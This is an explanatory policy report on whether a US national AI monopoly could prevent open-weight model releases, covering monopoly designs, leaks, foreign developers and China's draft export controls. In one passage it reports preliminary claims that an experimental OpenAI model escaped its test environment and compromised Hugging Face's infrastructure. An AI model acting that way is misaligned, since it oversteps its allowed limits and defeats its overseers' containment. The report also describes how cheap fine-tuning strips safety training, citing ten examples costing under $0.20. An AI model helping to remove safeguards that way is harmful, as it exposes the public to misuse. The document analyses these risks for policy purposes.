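# Could a national AI monopoly stop the release of open-weight models?

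## What open-weight release and a government monopoly would mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have both released strong open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Frontier models are those among the most capable in existence at a given time. Under a national monopoly on frontier AI, only a government project could lawfully develop such models in that country. Some people want a monopoly of this kind in the United States, partly because they hope it would keep the weights of dangerous models off the internet. Whether it would do so depends a good deal on what "monopoly" and "stopping a release" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

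### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training makes a huge number of small corrections to the weights, and when it ends the developer saves their final values to a file, which holds most of what the developer paid for in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats the weights as the part of a model that matters most for governance, because whoever has them can put the model to new uses without repeating the training.

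A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is an ordinary file of about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a good laptop's drive. Running the model is harder because the machine has to hold the weights in fast memory. For a model this size, that takes a server with several data-centre chips, which a small company can rent by the hour.

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, users send requests to its servers and receive only answers. The developer can refuse a request, screen an answer, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine or a rented one, without the developer's involvement.

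A downloader can also copy the file and pass it on. Nobody can recall the copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the distinctive features of open-weight release. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), which costs far less than the original training. A hospital might do this to teach a model medical vocabulary, and someone else might do it to remove the model's safeguards.

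Developers use two main kinds of safeguard, and both are less effective once a model can be downloaded. The first is filters that check requests and answers on the company's servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The second is training the model itself to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are part of the weights, so they are included in the download, but Özcan and colleagues say that fine-tuning can alter them with minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as its behaviour at release.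 Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Open-weight release discloses less than full open source. In the scientific and software traditions, open source means that the code, data and methods are all public, so others can rebuild the work from scratch. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and some of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the model, but the weights alone are enough to run, change or misuse it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in a 2024 report that a model can be open at one stage and closed at another. For example, a developer may publish a base model but keep private the consumer product it builds on top. A rule against releasing a model would have to specify which version it covers.

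A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many outputs from one model and trains a second model on them, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities. The developer only needs access to the first model through a company's servers. A government project could therefore keep its weights perfectly secure and still pass on some of its model's abilities to anyone allowed to use it, including people who publish weights of their own.

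### Three forms a monopoly could take

Every version of a monopoly includes a legal ban on frontier development outside the project. The versions differ in who owns the computers, who employs the researchers and who holds the weights.

The easiest kind of government monopoly to picture is a single state laboratory. The government builds the data centres, hires the researchers as staff or contractors, and keeps the model weights on its own machines. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, usually seem to mean something like this.

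Alternatively, the government could merge the existing companies, or at least their frontier divisions, and run them as one project. The firms would supply the staff and chips, and might keep a share of the income. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), considers several designs for a single project. In one, the project does only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It must then share access to models close to the frontier with private companies, which fine-tune them and compete to sell the results. The weights would stay in one place if the companies did their fine-tuning on the project's servers, but could leak from any of the companies if the project gave them copies.

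Under the third form, firms stay private but work under exclusive licences. The law forbids anyone to train a frontier model without a licence, and the government grants very few. It also attaches conditions, which could include a ban on publishing weights. Forethought describes a similar system, in which a developer needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, but classes it as a way to govern several projects rather than as a single project. That seems right, because a licence open to every applicant who meets a safety standard is ordinary regulation. Licensing becomes a monopoly only when the government stops admitting new firms and treats the licensees as its contractors.

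Some designs fall between these forms. In a Forethought podcast on international projects, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss an "Intelsat model", named after the satellite communications body, which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. A national equivalent would presumably be a chartered company with a legal monopoly and paying customers.

### Gradual influence over firms

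A government can gain a great deal of control over AI companies without fully nationalizing them. Some analysts call it "soft nationalization" when the state gradually adds means of control (security requirements, inspections, limits on who may buy the product, defence contracts, perhaps a shareholding) while the companies remain in private hands. In their view, the line between regulation and nationalization is blurred, and outright state ownership is a last resort.

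A move toward a government monopoly may have begun. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service, then designated the company a supply chain risk. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, treats that dispute as the first of three stages: the government obtains access to a model, then sets the direction of the work, then takes control of the company. The later stages are an invented scenario, in which key researchers leave, the company falls behind, and the frontier moves to domestic competitors, foreign laboratories or open source. If that happened, controlling one company would not keep strong weights private and might make their release more likely.

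For open weights, soft nationalization differs from a monopoly much more in exclusivity than in ownership. Government pressure on Anthropic restricts only Anthropic, so a start-up or university outside the government's attention can still train a model and publish it, unless a general rule also covers it. A state laboratory that competes with private ones is not a monopoly, however large it is. Much of the effect on open weights that people attribute to a national project would therefore come from the ban on outsiders, and a government could in principle forbid the publication of strong models' weights while leaving the industry otherwise unchanged.

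As of late 2026 the United States has no monopoly in any of the three forms. Nationalization was still only a demand at the end of October, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. An opinion piece from the same month, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, says the country lacks even licensing, mandatory independent testing before deployment, or a legal power to halt frontier development. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with six companies, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department computing platform for AI in science, built with private partners. The executive order that set it up, the White House's *Launching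 the Genesis Mission* (2025), invokes the Manhattan Project but does not ban anyone else's work. The private partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, so the government's largest AI project depends on the firms that a monopoly would absorb or license.

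### Four routes to publication

Suppose that Washington did create a monopoly. Strong weights could still become public by four routes.

A national AI project might publish open-weight models itself, because governments can want them for research, industry or influence abroad. Özcan and colleagues noted signs in mid-2025 of growing White House support for American leadership in open-weight AI, and a project under such a government could well publish some of its models.

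An insider could leak a model's weights, or an intruder could steal them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. An intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, but a leaker who posts them on a public site makes them available to everyone at once.

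Nothing currently prevents another American developer from training a comparable model and publishing it after minimal evaluation, even if one company considers such a model too dangerous to release. A monopoly would be intended to prevent this.

Finally, a developer abroad could publish a model of similar strength. American users could then download it like anyone else.

The table shows which of these routes each form of monopoly directly affects, assuming the ban on outside frontier work is in force.

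| Form of monopoly | The project's own release | Leak or theft | Another domestic developer | Release abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state laboratory | Yes: officials decide | Yes: the state runs the security | Yes: through the ban | No |
| Merged companies under state direction | Yes: officials decide | Yes, across all the sites and staff it inherits | Yes: the main firms are inside, and the ban covers the rest | No |
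| Private firms under exclusive licences | Yes: through licence terms | Partly: the state sets the standard, each firm guards its own copy | Yes: through refusal of a licence | No |

The "yes" for other domestic developers applies only to frontier models, because the ban covers nothing else. If the legal threshold rises as the frontier advances, then in two years any company may be free to train and publish a model that only the project could lawfully train this year. The "no" in the last column means only that an American ban does not bind foreign developers. A monopoly could still affect their releases indirectly, for instance by leaving them fewer American models to distil.

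### What "stop" could mean

In the strictest sense, stopping the release of open-weight models means that nobody anywhere publishes weights above some level of capability. All four routes have to stay closed, and the effort fails if anyone uploads such weights even once.

In a weaker sense, stopping release means that no American developer publishes such weights. A monopoly might achieve this completely and change very little for the public if people can download an equally strong foreign model. Stopping American releases would still matter a great deal to someone who wants to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, but little to someone worried about terrorists getting a capable model, because they could use the foreign one.

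Stopping open-weight release can also mean delaying it. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this lag at only several months. If, hypothetically, a monopoly lengthened the lag from six months to eighteen, the public would get the same capability a year later. The extra year is valuable if people use it, for example, to fix the software flaws that the model would help attackers find.

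The last sense is that developers may publish only weaker models. This resembles delay, because a longer delay also leaves the best open model further behind the best closed one, but their effects can differ over time. If the permitted level is relative to the frontier, it rises every year. Forethought raises the possibility of a relative rule, though for sales between AI projects and not for publication. The leading project would have to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation (the number of arithmetic operations, adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. Under a similar rule for public release, every capability would eventually reach the public. An absolute ceiling, such as a ban on publishing any model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon, would not rise with the frontier. It would keep that capability from the public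 only for as long as developers in other countries observed it too.

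## Three views of what a monopoly would achieve

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether foreign developers would comply with an absolute ceiling on open-weight models, and just as much about what an American monopoly could do without foreign help. Some think a monopoly would keep the most dangerous weights private because so few organizations can train those models. Others expect developers abroad to keep releasing open models, so a monopoly would leave the United States without strong open models of its own and not much safer. A third group thinks the outcome depends on chips, hosting companies and other governments, so a monopoly is neither sufficient nor necessary to stop release.

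Most of the relevant writers were answering a different question, such as who should own the AI companies or whether the US government should ban Chinese models. Even the prominent advocates of public ownership do not promise that it would end open release. The case that a monopoly would work therefore combines premises from several people, not all of whom would accept the conclusion.

### A monopoly would hold back the models that matter

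The case for expecting a monopoly to work goes roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models, and only a few organizations can afford to train those.
2. Companies publish weights for commercial reasons, which a state project would not have.
3. One project is easier to guard than several, so its weights are less likely to leak.
4. A monopoly therefore keeps the strongest weights private for as long as the project stays ahead.

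Frontier training is expensive mainly because of the chips it takes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at roughly three-quarters and China's at about 15%. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) If those shares hold, a law governing American data centres would cover most of the machines that could train a frontier model. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a 2025 appeal for American open models, says a leading open developer needs at least 10,000 top-end GPUs. Most universities cannot afford that many, but a large company can.

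Companies that publish weights may hope to win over developers or to undercut a rival's paid product. A government project with no domestic competitors would have neither motive. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a similar point about access in general in Forethought's research note on a single Western project. Competition pushes companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices, and a single project would not face that pressure. Hadshar and Davidson see this as a drawback because everyone outside the project would have less use of advanced AI, though someone who fears open weights might welcome it.

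On security, Hadshar and Davidson reason that a single project would have fewer systems that could fail, a bigger budget and probably the best protection the government can offer. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. They cannot tell whether the weights would be safer on balance, but they think centralizing is more likely to stop less capable thieves than China, which has great resources and would try harder. Less capable thieves may matter more for open release, because a criminal or an activist is more likely than a spy agency to post stolen weights online.

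Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless lean against a single project. They expect it to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could achieve some of the same effect. They find the consequences for the race with China unclear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to be careful, but China might centralize in response. Their main worry is concentrated power. A single project would work closely with the government, and no domestic rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, so a small group could more easily seize permanent control. Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralizing is "probably net bad", and they say they could be wrong if, for instance, only a centralized project could achieve good enough security. They discuss the theft of weights and making the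 leading project sell the weights of its weaker models to other projects, but not developers who publish weights for anyone to download.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early case for expecting a national project in a 2024 essay. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led AGI programme, and that Washington would commit fully to one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes this vision as an American "Manhattan project for AI" that competes with a similar project in China. An American project meant to beat China would have an obvious reason to keep its weights private, but Beijing would decide what the Chinese project published.

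The 2026 calls for nationalization have other aims. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if investors give up on them. Their research would continue in something like national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres as utilities. One reason they doubt the companies' future is that open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind, give similar models away. Their plan does not cover those developers and allows for "any remaining private labs", so it is public ownership without a monopoly. They also hope that democratic oversight would make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. They do not say whether "open" means published weights, but if it does, the new national laboratories would release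 open-weight models themselves.

Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators under the bill would block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He opens by arguing that nobody can trust the companies' owners, and that argument does not involve open weights. He asks for a change of owner, though someone who regards AI as a weapon would presumably not want its weights online either.

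So the people who most want a state takeover do not claim that it would end open release, and the people who analyse its security benefits focus on theft. The premises could still be true, in which case no American would publish frontier weights, and the rest of the world would have to wait for a foreign developer to catch up. A monopoly would stop release everywhere only if every foreign developer also stayed behind or kept its best weights private.

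### Open weights would keep coming from elsewhere

Sceptics begin with the strong open models that already come from outside the United States. Their argument is roughly this:

1. American law does not bind foreign developers, some of whom publish models close to the frontier.
2. When a government or company restricts one model, other people can often reproduce its abilities by different means.
3. Users who cannot get American open models download foreign ones.
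4. A monopoly would therefore cost the United States its own open models while the public could still download dangerous ones.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), and it intensified a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Eight days later, 25 companies and other organizations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the French developer Mistral, and Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI and Google joined a day later, and the list soon passed 200, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation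 Capital. The longer list, in Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also includes Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic is on neither list.

Nvidia's letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" and to avoid premature restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". It doesn't discuss a government monopoly, which would concentrate frontier models about as much as possible.

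Many of these companies sell chips or hosting to people who run open models, or build their own products on them, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about safety. OpenAI and Google are more interesting signatories because they earn money from closed models, but signing did not commit them to publishing anything. At least one real example supports the argument about defenders. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recounts preliminary reports that an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to do the forensic analysis.

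*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the fullest case that a model's abilities spread even when the model itself is withheld. Its main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a few organizations to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, the institute says, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models in parallel. This is some evidence for the claim, but repeating a discovery is usually easier than making it, and the firms were searching code that Mythos had already searched.

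R Street Institute also points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both went down worldwide for 18 days. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2. The institute says it scores within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, but doesn't name the test. Zhipu must have finished the model before the shutdown, but the shutdown gave customers a reason to try it and showed them that Washington could switch off an American model they relied on.

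The ATOM Project has the best data on which open models people use, with download figures for six leading providers. By August 2025 American and Chinese models each had about 300 million downloads on Hugging Face, and the Chinese total was growing faster. Meta's Llama models fell from nearly half of new fine-tuned versions in the autumn of 2024 to 15% a year later, when the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 40%. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a later ATOM report that puts Qwen's share at 69% by February 2026.

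Users moved to Chinese models because those models had improved and came with simpler licences, even though American companies were free to publish their own throughout. Users would probably also move if the law removed the open American models, though the figures don't show how many would pay for a closed American model instead.

According to The ATOM Project, the main loss would be in research. Scientists need models they can take apart and retrain, and they use foreign ones when American ones are not good enough. Much of the research on a popular training method, in which software checks a model's answers, already uses the Chinese Qwen models. The project calls for several American laboratories with more than 10,000 leading GPUs each, all publishing their models, which is close to the opposite of a monopoly. It also raises concerns about hidden backdoors and censored answers in Chinese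 models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that domestic rules penalizing open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.

The sceptics' conclusion is a little too strong, because a monopoly on frontier models would not remove every American open model. In November 2025 The ATOM Project counted about twenty American laboratories that release good models, roughly as many as in China, but many of the American models are small. A model with a few billion parameters would fall below any plausible threshold for a frontier ban. The ban would apply to the large, leading models the project wants the country to build.

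Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that restriction may make misuse harder to see. He thinks open models are too easy to copy across borders for any one country to contain them. Some people who lose lawful access turn to informal channels and others to foreign providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. He also points out that most countries cannot train large models, so open weights are one of their few ways to get advanced AI that they control. If American weights disappeared, these countries would presumably rely more on Chinese ones.

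His evidence for this displacement is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show people getting around restrictions, but neither involves the withdrawal of an open model. Downloading a model is also easier than smuggling crates of hardware, which probably strengthens his point but makes the smuggling figures a poor guide to how many people would switch.

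Adam Thierer's objection to state control is broader, and he does not mention open weights. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both outright government ownership and partial stakes in companies. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, while officials would have to choose which companies to favor, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. His main precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it. Thierer also fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would use it to influence their models' output.

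Thierer argues that a state project would improve its models more slowly than private companies would have. If so, foreign open models would catch up sooner and a monopoly would gain less time. He supports the claim with the history of regulated industries, which may be a poor guide to the well-funded crash programme that most advocates of a national project have in mind.

The sceptics' argument is weakest on China. R Street Institute acknowledges that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. It sees this as a reason to support American open models, since they might soon be the only ones that neither government restricts. Someone who wants open release to end could draw the opposite conclusion, because if China stopped publishing models, American developers would be the main source left, and a monopoly could stop their releases.

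### Chips, hosts and other governments would decide the outcome

Some people accept that foreign models would keep coming but still want governments to restrain dangerous releases. They look for controls that work on a model wherever it was trained. They think a monopoly is insufficient because publication abroad is the one route left open, and unnecessary because a government can ban publication or require safety tests no matter who owns the laboratories.

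Bostrom shows how much control a government could keep without owning the companies that build AGI. In his proposal, private companies build AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, and the United States promises not to nationalize them. The government can still block products it considers unsafe, vet technical staff against espionage, and shut down work on more advanced models until companies meet safety and security standards. Those powers could easily include a ban on publishing certain weights. Hadshar and Davidson likewise think the government could in principle secure several projects, either by protecting them itself or by making companies pay for protection.

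Other proposals deal with release directly. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly the safer they have shown it to be. A proposal in Just Security would test every model, including Chinese open-weight models, for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and could require a pass for access to the American market. Unlike a monopoly, this would give Washington some influence over foreign developers, though mainly through business customers. A bank would avoid a model that had failed the tests, but someone who wanted help with an attack could still download it.

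Gomes would put the controls in the chips. A chip could produce a cryptographic record of what it runs, a process called attestation, and could limit large jobs that lack such a record. Weights could then circulate widely while the hardware enforced rules on their use. He also proposes an international body that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He admits that older chips would lack the mechanism, that attestation is hard to run at scale, and that it raises civil liberties questions. Compressed versions of open models already run on consumer hardware, so controls on data-centre chips would miss some users even after the old chips wore out.

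Part of Gomes's argument also applies to the state project. He cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples and less than $0.20. A national project that kept its weights secret but let customers fine-tune its models would have the same weakness unless it screened their training data. Rules based on the size of a training run would not catch such changes, because they require very little computation.

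Hosting companies can restrict access to copies of a model outside a monopoly's control. Hugging Face, which had more than two million public models by 2025, is an American company under US jurisdiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal from such sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Determined users can still find a copy on another site or on somebody's drive. Removal therefore reduces how many people use a model but doesn't make it unavailable, and it works best when hosts in several countries cooperate.

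That is one reason other governments matter. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese open models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, or an American start-up's improved version that someone later hosts in Europe. Washington could legislate for both companies, but it would need European help with the version hosted in Europe. Foreign governments may be less willing to help a project that excludes them. Bostrom calculates that a nationalized American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence, and he thinks a chance to invest would make rival states less hostile and perhaps less inclined to race. By the same reasoning, a country with no stake in the American project has more reason to fund its own open model, or at least to tolerate one.

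Most of these proposals depend on things that do not yet exist. There is no international inspectorate for AI, and chips with reliable attestation would take years to replace the ones in use. A monopoly would leave large gaps, but the United States could set one up without anyone else's permission. If the danger is close, that may matter more than the advantages of a better system that would arrive too late.

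### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much concentrated power to accept in exchange for safety. Much of it, though, turns on questions of fact:

1. Would Chinese developers keep releasing weights? Sceptics need the answer to be yes. If it is no, an American monopoly could make a large difference.
2. How far do open models depend on American models and chips? If foreign developers rely heavily on distillation, a project that sold less access would slow them down too.
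3. Who else could train and publish a strong model? The case for a monopoly assumes very few candidates, and each new one weakens it.
4. What powers does Washington already have to forbid a release? If they are adequate, it can stop American publication without taking over the industry.
5. Are model weights protected speech? If courts say they are, a ban on publication could fail with or without a monopoly around it.
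6. Could a government project keep its own weights secret? One serious leak would put its best model in the hands of the people it was meant to exclude.
7. What can anyone do about weights after publication? Nobody disputes that copies survive, but people differ on how much removal from the main sites achieves.
8. How much time would a monopoly buy? A few months might not justify the cost, while several years could be enough to prepare defences.
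9. Could bans on use, or an agreement with China, restrain the models that a monopoly cannot reach? If an agreement is feasible, the United States might not need a monopoly, and if it is not, a monopoly might achieve only a delay.

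## Whether Chinese developers would keep releasing weights

How much an American monopoly could achieve depends largely on what Chinese developers do. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Those companies kept releasing weights through the summer of 2026. But in October the Chinese government proposed export rules that would require a licence for their largest models, and by mid-November Alibaba had released a flagship model without its weights.

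### The models and who uses them

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. It was then the largest open model in the world, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks, it scored 57, three points behind the best closed American model, as Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, scored 51.

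Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or resell the model with almost no conditions. It published the weights of a successor, GLM-5.3, in August.

Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but used to keep its largest ones, the Max series, closed. Three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights. Alibaba released a later Qwen flagship without publishing the weights.

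DeepSeek's main model of 2026 is V4. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), DeepSeek, Z.ai, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo models, all have models near or above one trillion parameters, but none has one above two trillion.

Rogin and Frankel say that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handle close to 60% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. That share has nearly tripled since January. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, so the figure may overstate Chinese use elsewhere. Some governments have also funded models built on Chinese ones. Japan's national AI programme helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, whose configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security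 News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

### Why the companies publish

Publishing weights costs a company revenue, because any firm with servers can then sell access to the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these firms pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Chinese companies have accepted the lost revenue for several reasons.

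Chinese developers release weights partly to gain attention. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 by publishing a strong reasoning model, and that other start-ups then saw that an open release could help them attract investors and staff. He adds that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If a company publishes its weights, users can supply the computing to run the model.

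Outside developers also improve a published model and build products on it. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media that this is particularly useful to a company trying to catch up with or displace an incumbent.

Open weights also help with customers who distrust Chinese suppliers. A European bank may be unwilling to send its records to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Z.ai used a similar argument in June, just after the US government restricted two Anthropic models. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the company marketed GLM-5.2 by promising any business access wherever it was based.

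Most of these reasons apply to companies that are behind, short of chips or little known. They would weaken if Chinese companies caught up with the American leaders and could sell access directly. That has begun to some extent, since Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service.

### Why Beijing has allowed it

Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop these releases, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

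They also had reasons to like open releases, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may win some goodwill and cloud business, and undercut the expensive products of the American leaders. Cheung and Wang (2026) add in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps offset a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Domestic chipmakers also get a model to tune their hardware for. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China, links a state fund's planned investment in DeepSeek to this benefit. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted V4 to Huawei's chips, so wider use of its models could create demand for Chinese hardware.

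President Xi Jinping endorsed openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing. Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a commitment to open weights. Openness was the first of four views on AI development that Xi offered, but "security and controllability" was the second, and he closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Xi's phrase for openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

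Chinese officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, compares the idea to the controls the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in June because of their hacking abilities.

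Webster considers two risks that might turn Beijing against open weights. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the most capable models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity and the state closely monitors every platform that reaches many citizens. He finds the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. As of August, that risk had not been enough to change Beijing's position, perhaps because British and American government testers had rated the top Chinese models well behind the leading models in offensive cyber ability.

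### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would bar companies from exporting the prohibited technologies and require a licence for the restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the revision, lists six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The table groups related entries and relies mainly on another law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

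| AI technology | Proposed status | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Large models offered as a service after training on "core data" | Prohibited | Use of such data in training |
| Generation of malicious code that changes to avoid detection | Prohibited | Technical thresholds, plus the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings | Prohibited | Use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
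| Systems that verify whether media are authentic, for risks from cross-border data transfers | Prohibited | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture | Licence | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking |
| Large models offered as a service after training on "important data" | Licence | Use of such data, with exceptions |
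| Agent planning, tool use, cooperation between agents and strategic decision-making | Licence | Performance thresholds |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Specified benchmarks |
| Detection of synthetic media; hiding data in images and video | Licence | For detection, at least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages | Licence | Performance thresholds |
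| Design of AI chips and memory chips | Licence | Technical thresholds |
| Networking and scheduling for large computing clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 accelerator cards, plus technical thresholds |

The entry on the core technology of large models is the most important one for open weights. It sets three thresholds, and a model that meets any one of them needs a licence.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same computation threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 still does. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have crossed it.

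The size threshold already catches some models. ChinaTalk counts four above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers can build such large models with little computation because they use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token (a word or part of a word). Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, this model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with seven trillion if all its parameters were active.

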